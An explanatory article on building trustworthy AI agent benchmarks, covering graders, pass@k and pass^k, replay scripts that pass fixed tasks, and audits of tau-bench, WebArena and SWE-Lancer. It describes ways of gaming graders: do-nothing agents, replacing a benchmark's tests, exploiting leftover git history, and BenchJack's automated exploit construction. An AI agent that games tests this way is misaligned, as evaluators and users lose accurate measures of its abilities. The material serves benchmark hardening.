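# Designing trustworthy benchmarks for AI agents: exploitable tasks, replay and error bars

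## How an agent benchmark produces a score

An agent benchmark is a standard set of tasks that measures what an AI agent can do in software, such as booking a flight, repairing a bug or changing a phone setting. AI companies quote the results when they release a model, and other people use them to choose between models. Older AI tests mostly asked for an answer and compared it with an answer key. An agent takes many steps and changes things along the way, so the benchmark needs a way to check from the resulting booking, file or code whether the agent did the job.

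An *agent* here means a language model together with its *scaffold*, the software that turns the model's output into taps, keystrokes or commands and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out that a test of an agent always measures the model and scaffold together, so the same model can score differently in another scaffold. The *environment* is the software the agent acts in, such as a desktop, website, phone app or code repository.

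### From reset to success rate

A phone agent might be asked to "Send $50 to Alice." *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) presents DigiWorld, a benchmark of 15 Android apps with a similar task template, "Send $<amount> to <recipient>". Every attempt at a DigiWorld task goes through a reset, an execution and a verification.

At the reset, a script loads a prepared database into the payment app, with $180 in the wallet, twelve contacts including Alice, and three old payments in the history. The script also picks the colour theme and opens the app on its home screen. Together, these make up the *initial state*. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), a phone benchmark from Google, even sets the device clock to 15:34 UTC on October 15, 2023 before every task, so that anything that depends on the date behaves the same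 way each time.

A *configuration* is one concrete version of the task, with a specific amount, recipient, database, theme and opening screen. The same task with fifty contacts instead of twelve would be a different configuration. A benchmark is *static* if each task always starts from the same initial state.

Once the agent starts, the scaffold gives the model the instruction and a screenshot. The model produces an action, such as tapping a button or typing text, and the scaffold carries it out and takes a new screenshot. This loop repeats until the agent stops or reaches a step limit. One complete attempt is a *run*, also called a rollout, trajectory or trial.

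The last part is the *grader*, which is the program, test suite or model that determines whether the run succeeded. For the payment, a few database queries can check that there is exactly one new payment, of $50, to Alice's account, and that the wallet now holds $130. The grader needs the initial state as well as the final one, because otherwise a $50 payment to Alice from last week would also match. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines a task as a description, an initial state S₀, a set of tools and a verifier v, and counts a run that ends in state S_f as successful if v(S_f, S₀) = 1. The agent's closing message ("I've sent the money") doesn't affect the result.

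The success rate is the share of runs that the grader passes. DigiWorld has 387 task templates, so evaluating one model at 20 runs each produces 7,740 verdicts, which are combined into one percentage. The builder must also decide whether to give credit for partly completed tasks, and this can change the score substantially. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) graded 1,000 desktop tasks with about seven checks per task. GPT-5.4 passed 88.4% of the checks on an average task but completed only 68.3% of the tasks in full.

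### Four ways of grading

Programming tasks are usually graded with unit tests, which are small programs that run the agent's code and check what it does. Chen, Tworek and colleagues argued for them in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) because so many different programs can do the same job that similarity to a reference solution is a poor measure of correctness. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, uses two groups of tests (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The first group fails before the repair and must pass after it, which shows that the bug is gone. The second group passes before the repair and must still pass afterwards, which shows that the repair broke nothing else. Tests can still be loose enough to accept a wrong repair or narrow enough to reject a correct one. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models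 often failed and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

Text matching suits tasks that end in an answer, such as "What is my balance?" The grader checks either that the whole reply matches a stored string or that the reply contains that string. Requiring the whole reply to match can reject answers over harmless differences. Anthropic describes a grader that expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" wrong. Checking only that the reply contains the string can accept bad answers. If the stored string is "$180", an agent passes by listing every number in the app, or by replying "the balance is not $180".

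State comparison, the method used in the payment example, checks where the run ended and ignores the route. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, requires the final database to be identical to a stored goal database and also searches the agent's replies for facts the customer needed. The database comparison works only if the task has a single correct ending. To find instructions that allowed more than one, the researchers ran each shopping task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes. They also acknowledged that a run can pass without being a proper success, because an agent could process a return without first getting the customer's consent, as the rules required, and still produce the same database.

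A language model used as a judge reads the record of the run, usually screenshots and actions, and gives a verdict. It needs no custom code for each task and can handle unexpected solutions, but it can miss small details. Wei and colleagues had people label 120 runs. Their programmed checkers agreed with the human labels on 113 runs, while a model judge agreed on 95. The judge missed errors that are barely visible on a screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells.

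That comparison somewhat favors the programs. Wei and colleagues had excluded the 17 tasks that code could not fully check, for example because it could not tell whether an arrow in a diagram joins the right two boxes. The programs had also been through a round of repairs. Before the repairs, their agreement with the human labels was 85.2%, much nearer to the judge's 79%.

On web tasks, strict rule-based graders tend to understate how often agents succeed, while lenient model judges tend to overstate it. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks. When the benchmarks' rule-based graders passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but those graders passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts counted as successes. The model judge whose passes the experts confirmed most often, built on GPT-4o, passed 83.1% of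 the successes, but about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures.

A judge's leniency depends a good deal on its design. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges pass a failed run. The rate was at least 45% for the judge that comes with the WebVoyager benchmark, at least 22% for another called WebJudge, and between 1% and 8% for their own. Their judge writes its criteria before it sees the run, then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It also ran on a newer model than the standard versions of the other two, which may account for part of the gap.

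### Task validity and outcome validity

A benchmark score reflects an agent's ability only if two conditions hold, which *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls task validity and outcome validity. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It fails when an agent can complete the task without that ability, or has the ability but can't complete the task. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. It fails when the grader passes an incomplete task or rejects a completed one.

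Suppose the payment app always opens with a large button in the middle of the screen labeled "Pay again: Alice, $50." A script that only taps the middle of the screen would send the money. The grader would be right to report a success, but task validity would fail because the result doesn't show whether an agent can find a contact or enter an amount. Task validity would also fail if the wallet held only $30, because even a perfect agent could not pay. DigiWorld automatically checks for both kinds of problem before any agent starts. A program confirms that the balance covers the amount, then runs the grader on the initial state and discards any configuration that already passes.

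Suppose the task is sound, but the grader only searches the final screen for "Alice" and "$50". An agent that fills in the form but never presses "Send" would pass because both are on the screen, so the grader lacks outcome validity. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the agent pays Alice from a linked bank account, which the instruction allows, a grader that checks the wallet balance would fail the agent because the wallet still holds $180.

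The distinction is useful because it determines whether the task must be repaired, as with the "Pay again" button, or the grader, as when it mistakes a filled-in form for a payment.

### One success, at least one, or all

An agent that succeeds once may fail on the next try, so a benchmark has to say what it counts. Let p be the chance that a run of a given task succeeds, and suppose that runs do not influence one another. Then:

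- pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is p.
- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.
- pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is pᵏ. (The caret is part of the name, pronounced "hat".)

If an agent has a probability p = 0.6 of solving a task on each of k = 5 independent attempts, its pass@1 is 0.6. The chance that all five attempts fail is 0.4⁵ = 0.01024, so pass@5 is about 0.99. The chance that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, so pass^5 is about 0.08. The same agent can therefore score 60%, 99% or 8% on the same task, depending on the metric.

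Whether pass@k or pass^k is more relevant depends on how much harm a failure does. Chen and colleagues used pass@k for code generation, where a programmer can take a hundred drafts, run the tests on each and keep one that works, and the bad drafts do no harm. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service, where every customer expects the same treatment. A payment is more like customer service, since a failed attempt may already have sent $50 to the wrong person. D'Oro and colleagues object to pass@k for agents for this reason. They also prove that on a fixed, deterministic task, pass@k equals the expected success rate of replaying recordings.

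Nobody knows p in practice; evaluators estimate it from n runs, c of which succeeded. Putting c/n into the formula for pass@k gives a biased result, as Chen and colleagues showed. They instead count groups of k runs among the n and take the share that contain at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The matching estimate for pass^k, from Yao and colleagues, is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups in which every run succeeded. Say the agent pays Alice correctly in 6 of 10 runs. There are 252 possible groups of five. None consists only of failures, as there are just four failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1. Six groups consist only of successes, which makes the estimate of pass^5 6/252, or 0.024. If the true p is 0.6, the true value is 0.078, more than three times as high. The estimator is right on average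 over many repetitions, but ten runs are few.

For a whole benchmark, the evaluator works out the figure for each task and then averages. The order matters, because two benchmarks with the same pass@1 can differ widely on the other two measures:

| Tasks in the benchmark | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Half have p = 1, half have p = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

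Real results are closer to the second row. On τ-bench's shopping tasks, GPT-4o had a pass^1 (the same as pass@1) of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

This arithmetic assumes that runs are independent, but according to *ReliabilityBench*, real runs often are not. In Anthropic's internal tests, for example, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the git history (the log of code changes) left over from earlier runs. A machine short of memory can also make several runs fail together. This is why each run should start from a clean reset.

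### Two sources of variation

The agent may succeed in one run and fail in the next for two reasons. First, a language model picks its output partly at random, so on the same screen it may tap "Contacts" in one run and "Request money" in another. Second, the environment may change between runs. A list of fifty contacts with two Alices and a dark theme is a different problem from a list of three names on a white background. D'Oro and colleagues separate these two sources of variation because the first affects how reliably the agent solves a given problem, and the second affects how well it performs across problems.

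Repeating runs reduces the error from an agent's randomness, but not the error from testing too few configurations of a task. For example, two agents might each average 60% across ten configurations of the payment task. One succeeds in 60% of its runs on every configuration. The other always succeeds on six configurations and never on the remaining four, perhaps because it cannot find the "Send" button in some themes. If the benchmark contains only one of the ten configurations, the second agent scores either 100% or 0%, and even a thousand more runs will not bring its score closer to 60%.

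Randomness from the agent and randomness from its environment can be hard to separate. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, so the conversation differs from run to run even though the database and the customer's instructions stay fixed. Repeated runs therefore measure the combined effect of both sources.

Four questions apply to any agent benchmark. Can a recording of an earlier success pass it? Can an agent fool the grader? Do its configurations vary as they would in real use? Do its published scores include an estimate of their uncertainty?

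## What can be proved about fixed tasks and recorded solutions

A recording can pass a task whenever the same actions always lead to the same result. Suppose a payment app opens on the same screen with the same three contacts every time. If an agent once paid Alice by tapping four points and typing "50", a script that repeats those steps will pay her again without using a model or reading the screen. Such a script is called a *replay agent*. D'Oro and colleagues proved that its score on a benchmark of such tasks should equal a familiar metric, pass@k.

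### The replay result

Suppose a static benchmark has N tasks and is deterministic, meaning the same actions from the same state always have the same effect. A source agent solves task i with probability pᵢ. Someone runs this agent k times on every task and, for each task with at least one run that the grader passed, stores the actions from one such run. The replay agent performs the stored actions and fails any task that has none. Its expected score equals the source agent's pass@k.

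The proof is short. All k runs of task i fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, so the script has a recording of that task with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. A replay starts from the same state as the original run, goes through the same states and ends in the same place, so the grader passes it again. The script therefore succeeds on task i exactly when it has a recording, and averaging over the tasks gives

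expected score = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] = pass@k.

On average, the script also does at least as well as the agent it came from. If the agent fails a task with probability q, the script fails it with probability qᵏ, which is never larger than q. With two or more runs, qᵏ is strictly smaller than q for any task the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

If every task has a success chance above zero, each (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the script's expected score approaches 100%. How fast this happens depends on the hardest tasks. A 95% chance of recording at least one success takes nine runs when p is 0.3 and about 300 when p is 0.01.

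As an example, take ten tasks, five with p = 0.9 and five with p = 0.3. The agent's own expected score is 60%.

| Runs per task | Easy tasks recorded | Hard tasks recorded | Script's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 75% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 83% | 92% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 99% |

These are averages over many scripts. A single script built from five runs has about a 40% chance of containing all ten solutions, in which case it always scores 100%, and about a 40% chance of missing exactly one.

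### What the proof assumes

Real software is rarely deterministic, so a slow page or a late pop-up can make a replay fail. If a good recording works with probability r, the script's expected score falls only to r times pass@k. In the example, a third of the replays could fail and the script would still match the score of the agent it came from.

Benchmark builders commonly and deliberately reset a task to an identical state before each run. OSWorld, a widely used desktop benchmark with 369 tasks, is typical. Each task loads a saved copy of a virtual machine with fixed files, open applications and window positions, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). Dropping these resets is not a remedy, because they keep one run from affecting the next.

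Replay can work even when the starting screens don't match exactly. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores runs the grader has passed and replays them when the same task comes up again. For each click, it keeps a small picture of the target, then finds that picture on the current screen and clicks there. The researchers changed the screen resolution between the first run and the replay so that the old coordinates would be wrong. With GPT-5.5 as its model, the agent still completed 145 of 159 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. This result shouldn't be read as a benchmark score, because the pool contained only tasks with a successful first run and the agent could ask the model for help when it couldn't find a target. It needed little help, though, as the median task used about 20,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes),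 compared with about 572,000 the first time.

The assumption that every task has some chance of success depends on the source agent. *ARPO* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) ran UI-TARS-1.5, a fairly small model, 16 times on each of the 369 OSWorld tasks, and only 128 tasks had even one success. A script built from those runs could score at most 35%. Some of the other 241 tasks were probably solvable with more attempts, since a task with a 10% success chance fails 16 times in a row about 19% of the time. If the agent can't solve some tasks at all, the script's score levels off at the share it can solve. A stronger model or a person can supply the missing recordings, and a single human demonstration of each task would be enough for 100%.

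Whoever builds the script must also find out which runs passed. Without the grader's verdicts, they could only store an arbitrary run of each task, and the expected score in the example would stay at 60% however many runs they made. A public grader provides those verdicts, but if it wrongly passed a recorded run, it will pass that run again on replay.

Independence between runs matters less than the other conditions. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ requires it, but even if runs influence one another, the script passes exactly those tasks on which at least one run succeeded.

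### The same problem in Atari games

Game researchers encountered this a decade earlier. The Arcade Learning Environment, introduced in 2013, lets programs play Atari 2600 games. The console had no built-in source of randomness. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that game programmers worked around this with a fixed-seed number generator that advanced once per frame, even on the title screen, so the human player's delay before starting made each game different. A program that always starts on the same frame gets the same game every time.

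An algorithm called the Brute took advantage of this. It stores the sequences of actions and screens it has encountered as a tree, follows the best branch found so far, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. Since nothing varies, it needs to try each branch only once. This amounts to *open-loop* control, in which a program carries out a fixed sequence of actions whatever happens, rather than *closed-loop* control, in which it responds to what it observes. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Brute had beaten the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 games. In the paper's own test, which used a different protocol and only five games, the Brute came first on two.

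Their remedy was *sticky actions*. At every time step, with probability 0.25, the environment repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. An agent that watches the screen can see that its character hasn't turned yet and try again or choose another action, while a recording continues with its next action regardless.

Only a change of action can be delayed, because repeating an action already under way makes no difference. Each change in a recorded script takes effect on time with probability 0.75, so a script with 20 changes runs exactly on time with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Most delays are short, since a delay of exactly d steps has probability 0.25ᵈ × 0.75 (the paper prints the exponent on the wrong factor). A script may still succeed after a short delay, so its chance of success may be higher than 0.3%. But a late move can leave the game in a state that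 the rest of the recording was not made for.

Machado and colleagues trained each method again with sticky actions. The table compares the Brute's average scores with those of DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen image.

| Game | Brute, fixed | Brute, sticky | DQN, fixed | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
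| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost most of its score on every game, while DQN barely changed. On Asterix and Space Invaders, sticky actions reversed the ranking.

Random starting points were a less reliable defence. Hausknecht and Stone began each game with between 0 and 499 idle frames. In every game but one, this changed the score of an agent that had memorized its moves, and in the remaining game the agent scored zero either way. The idle frames also hurt an agent trained to cope with some randomness, so Hausknecht and Stone preferred repeated actions. Machado and colleagues object that methods like the Brute still do well with random starts, because the game is deterministic once it begins. The two findings are compatible because the memorizing agent had learned from one starting point,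 whereas the Brute can grow a separate branch for each.

Sticky actions have been the default since version 0.5.0 of the software, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. But the foundation's *Environments* page still offers the older setup without them, and describes it as the most popular version.

### Varying the initial state

Sticky actions don't suit most office or phone software, because a repeated tap on "Send" could pay Alice twice. An agent that handled the repeated tap badly would not necessarily be bad at using a phone. D'Oro and colleagues instead vary the initial state, which is closer to what changes in real use.

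This invalidates the proof, which requires the replay to start from the same state as the original run. If Alice was third in a list of three contacts, the recording taps the third row. With fifty contacts, the third row may be Aaron, and the script would send him the money.

Variation helps only if there is enough of it. Suppose a task has M equally likely configurations, the source agent succeeds on each with probability p, and someone records n runs on randomly drawn configurations. One run yields a recording for a particular configuration with probability p/M, since it has to land on that configuration and succeed. After n runs, the chance of having a recording for the configuration that comes up in the test is

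1 − (1 − p/M)ⁿ.

With M = 1 this is pass@n, the original result. For p = 0.6 it gives:

| Configurations of the task | 5 recorded runs | 50 recorded runs | 500 recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 10 | 27% | 95% | about 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 8,000 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |

The last row is roughly the size of DigiWorld, which has over 8,000 configurations per task template. An evaluator can estimate an agent's average from a random sample of a few configurations, but a recorder has to cover most of the full set. Ten configurations would only multiply the recorder's work by ten.

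The formula assumes that a recording works only in its own configuration and that the script can detect which configuration it is facing. A blind script does worse because it can't choose between its recordings for a light and a dark theme. But a recording of "log out" may work everywhere if the button never moves, and D'Oro and colleagues expect some replays to succeed for this reason even in a varied benchmark. Protection against replay therefore depends on the number of configurations that require different actions. Ten colour schemes that leave every button in place don't protect against a blind script. Moving the buttons doesn't always prevent replay either, since Zhao and colleagues' picture-matching agent can cope with some buttons that move.

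### Keeping a varied test reproducible

If every evaluation draws fresh configurations, two laboratories may get different scores for the same agent only because one drew easier tasks. This problem is especially severe for tests on live websites, because nobody can go back to last month's version of a site.

*Random seeds* solve the technical part. A seed is a number that starts a pseudo-random generator, and the same seed always yields the same sequence of choices. If a benchmark publishes its generator, underlying data and seeds, anyone can rebuild the same wallets, contacts and screens. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), which turns equipment logs into agent tasks, similarly freezes the source data and selection settings so that a rerun recovers the same tasks in the same order.

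But publishing the seeds before the test turns a varied benchmark back into a fixed one. If the test uses 20 known configurations of each task and p is 0.6, recording a solution to every configuration takes an average of 33 runs per task. It is safer to publish the generator before the test and the seeds afterwards, and to draw new seeds for the next round. Others can then check the old result exactly, but solutions recorded from the old seeds will be of little use in the next round.

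The other option is a *sealed set* of configurations, which the organizers generate once, keep private and use to test every agent. Using the same test for all agents makes comparisons easier, but outsiders have to trust the organizers or wait for them to retire and release the set. The set also becomes less secret with use, because each detailed report of passes and failures reveals something about it, and a company that serves its model over the internet receives the task screens during the test.

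Some benchmarks give up some of the variation to make scores comparable. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests agents that call online tools, but for its leaderboard it replays recorded responses from those tools, because live scores would depend on the date of the run. Agents may take the recorded steps in a different order or make extra calls. However, a call with no close match in the recording returns an error, so the benchmark fails new solutions that use different calls, which reduces task validity.

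### The dispute over pass@k

D'Oro and colleagues conclude more broadly from their theorem that evaluators should not use pass@k for agents that operate software. They argue that the success rate on a single attempt is what matters in use, because a failed run, unlike a bad draft of a program, has already changed the application. They add that on a fixed benchmark, pass@k measures only whether a successful run exists that can be found and reused.

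*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recommends that evaluations of agents that repair software report pass@1 from several runs, with pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one. A large gap between pass@k and pass@1 indicates tasks that the agent can solve but often doesn't, and one between pass@1 and pass^k indicates successes that depend on luck.

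Much of the disagreement comes from differences between kinds of task. A coding agent can work in a disposable copy of the repository, so a failed attempt wastes only time and money. Even then, pass@k describes what a user would get only if the user can recognize the good attempt. A benchmark's tests identify it perfectly, but someone with a new bug usually doesn't have such tests, so pass@k is fairly called an "optimistic bound".

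Research on training also uses pass@k at large k to test whether an agent can ever solve a task, as in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compared a model before and after fine-tuning on Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks that *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduced, with 20 runs per task. Fine-tuning raised pass@1 by between 4 and 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 it had almost vanished. The training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve, which pass@1 alone would not have shown. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after training.

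The theorem rules out pass@k as a headline score, though it doesn't make the metric meaningless. At large k, pass@k gives nearly full credit for a task that the agent solves once in a hundred attempts, and that credit means little for an agent that sends payments.

The pass^k metric does not protect a fixed benchmark against recordings either, and would make the script look like an exceptionally reliable agent. In the ten-task example, the agent's pass^5 is about 30%. The script's expected pass^5 is 92%, the same as its ordinary score, because a replay that works once works every time.

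### Would anyone submit a recording?

The practical worry is that a model trained on a benchmark's own tasks, from the same initial states and with the same grader, may have learned part of a recorded solution without anyone intending to cheat. This could happen even if no AI laboratory would enter a replay script in a benchmark. D'Oro called the replay effect "maybe trivial" when presenting the work in a 2026 talk.

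ARPO, the training method of Lu and colleagues, comes close to this. It trains a model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to success, and it stores successful runs. When all of the model's new attempts at a task fail, the method adds a stored success for the model to learn from. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on 32 OSWorld tasks and tested it on those and 96 others. Its success rate rose from 43.8% to 81.25% on the 32 training tasks, a gain of 12 tasks, and from 55.2% to 56.3% on the other 96, a gain of one.

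Memorization would produce that pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the model memorized sequences of taps. The model may have learned something more general about those 32 tasks, such as where a program keeps a particular setting. Rerunning the trained tasks from altered initial states would help to separate the two explanations. The difference is secondary for a reader of the benchmark score, because in either case the gain hardly carried over to other tasks. Published scores do include gains of this kind. In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues trained on 128 of the 369 OSWorld tasks and reported a rise from 23.5% to 29.9% on the full benchmark, including the trained tasks.

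They were open about this, and other papers have also trained on benchmark tasks. *STEP* (2025) trained on 128 OSWorld tasks and 43 of AndroidWorld's 116. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) trained on OSWorld-Verified, resetting each run to the official initial state, and named two other benchmarks as its held-out tests. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* tested only on tasks that were not used to produce its training data, which is a cleaner approach.

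Explicit recordings also have legitimate uses. Zhao and colleagues designed their agent for offices where people fill in the same forms every week, and replaying a proven solution there saves time and money. But if an evaluator runs such an agent twice on a fixed benchmark without clearing its memory, the second score largely reflects solutions replayed from the first run.

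## Experiments with agents that do not do the task

An agent that does nothing, or never looks at the screen, should score close to zero on a sound benchmark. Researchers have built such agents to test benchmarks, and some matched or beat leading models. Scripts written to exploit faulty grading got nearly full marks on nine well-known benchmarks.

### Replaying recorded solutions

The replay theorem predicts that on fixed tasks, a script of recorded solutions will do at least as well as the model that supplied them. D'Oro and colleagues tested this on real benchmarks with a script of about one megabyte, containing solutions recorded from leading models' successful runs.

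The researchers used OSWorld, their own DigiWorld, and MobileWorld, a phone benchmark with 201 fixed tasks. The recordings for each benchmark came from the model that did best on it.

| Benchmark | Source model | Model's score | Script's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

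On OSWorld, the script's lead is half a percentage point, or about two of the 369 tasks, and the paper gives no error bars for these scores. If the tasks are independent trials, chance alone typically moves a 71% score by about 2.4 points in either direction. The result therefore doesn't show that the script is better than Claude, but it does show the benchmark's weakness, because a script that cannot see the screen did about as well as a model that can.

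The lead on MobileWorld is larger, about eight tasks, but it comes from less than half of the benchmark. D'Oro and colleagues left out 105 tasks. Forty needed online services they had no login details for, 57 relied on chat and social-network servers that were unstable on their machines, and eight shopping tasks failed in every run of every model. These are reasonable technical grounds, but dropping tasks with unstable servers probably helps a replay script, which can't adapt when something goes wrong, so 41.5% isn't an estimate for the full benchmark. Some of the remaining 96 tasks did need live websites, though, where replay should be harder.

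On DigiWorld, which changes the data, appearance and opening screen between runs, the script scored only about 15% as high as its source model. It still passed simple navigation tasks with a fixed button, such as "logout", but failed almost all tasks that depended on the data, such as searching or filtering a list.

DigiWorld also has different apps and tasks from the other two benchmarks, so variation isn't the only difference between the rows of the table. A cleaner experiment would be to replay the same recordings on DigiWorld with the variation switched off. By the theorem, the script should then do at least as well as Claude. But the script succeeded mainly where the variation left the correct actions unchanged, which already suggests that variation is the cause.

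### Doing nothing, or listing everything

A replay script at least contains real solutions. On τ-bench, the test of customer-service agents, an agent can pass many tasks without any.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel and refund a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, sees that it can't be refunded and refuses. The database should not change, and the grader checks that it hasn't. An agent that sends an empty reply and stops also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too.

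Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks are deliberately impossible in this way. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. Zhu gives the same 35% figure for OpenAI's o3-mini-high in a 2025 talk, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

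A do-nothing agent compares more favorably with real agents under pass^k, the metric Yao and colleagues introduced to reward consistent service. The do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every k, while a real agent's pass^k falls as k grows.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that prints the entire database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Printing doesn't change the database, so this agent also passes the impossible tasks. The extra 2 and 3.6 percentage points come from tasks where the grader checks for a short piece of text, such as "4", anywhere in the reply.

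For the impossible airline tasks, the benchmark should require some evidence of a justified refusal, for example that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it could not refund it. Deleting these tasks would remove a useful test, since knowing when to refuse is part of the job. Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score would not correct the results, because a real agent can fail an impossible task by granting the refund.

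The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, still scores its 50 airline tasks partly by the state of the database. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that the language model Qwen3-235B, run twice on each of these tasks, passed 39%. In 35 of the 100 runs, the model's only error was to make extra changes to the database. Avoiding such changes is therefore hard for a working agent, although an agent that does nothing avoids them automatically.

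WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of real websites, had similar problems. Some of its questions have no answer, and the correct response is to say so. A language model graded these responses and accepted an empty reply as correct. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of the tasks.

Other WebArena tasks only require the reply to contain a certain string, so adding wrong answers doesn't lower the score. The judge also made plain mistakes. When a question asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport, the judge accepted a reply whose two parts added up to 53 minutes, although the stored answer was 63. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's faults inflate scores by 1.4 to 5.2%, far less than τ-bench's faults do.

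A revised release, WebArena Verified, corrects answers and replaces the old graders with fixed rules. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* describes its evaluators as deterministic, so the judge that accepted empty replies should be gone. But the new graders can fail an agent that has completed its task. For some tasks, they check for a particular request from the browser to the website, and the agent in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) can create a forum post without sending that request. For this reason, that paper kept the original graders for many tasks.

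*Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent that operates web, desktop and phone software, corrected 71 wrong labels in WebArena. It also replaced the benchmark's string matching, which checked for required text in 176 tasks and an exact answer in 45, with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. The vote reduces random errors, but the judges are likely to share systematic errors because they are all the same model.

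In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), people review every run that the original grader failed and correct the verdict if the run succeeded. Nobody reviews the passes in the same way, so the correction can only raise scores, and an empty reply that passed would keep its point. The paper publishes both the original and the corrected scores, so readers can at least see how much they changed.

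A do-nothing agent is an easy test to run, and a benchmark can pass it. Zhu and colleagues ran one on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, and it scored 0%. But this test catches only the crudest faults. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) also tested graders with nearly complete solutions. For τ²-bench, they took an agent's run and removed the last action that changed the database. For SWE-bench Verified, they took the correct repair and deleted one of its added lines. A good grader accepts the complete solution and rejects the empty one. It also rejects the damaged one, unless the deleted part made no difference. Tests with damaged solutions need a known solution for each task, which many benchmarks already have.

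### Searching for flaws automatically

Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, by replacing the tests instead of doing the jobs. The tests were in an archive on a file system that the agent could use, and the archive's password only stopped the agent from reading them.

People can find such errors by reading the code, but new benchmarks appear every month. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a program that automates the search by directing a coding agent through a three-stage audit.

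1. **Reconnaissance.** The coding agent reads the benchmark's code, finds the scoring functions and lists the tasks. It then maps every point where something under the tested agent's control reaches the grader. In the payment example, these points would include the agent's final reply and the app's database.
2. **Flaw scan.** The coding agent checks the benchmark for eight classes of flaw and records where each one is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects. Ordinary code-scanning programs help to find simple patterns, but they miss many errors of logic.
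3. **Exploit construction.** The coding agent writes and runs an *exploit*, here a script that gets the highest score it can through the flaws, without solving any task. A second check removes exploits that break the rules of the audit.

The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way, use an ordinary scaffold and leave the benchmark's code untouched until the run begins. It may use only information and actions a model would have during a test. These rules matter because anyone can get full marks by editing the grader before the test.

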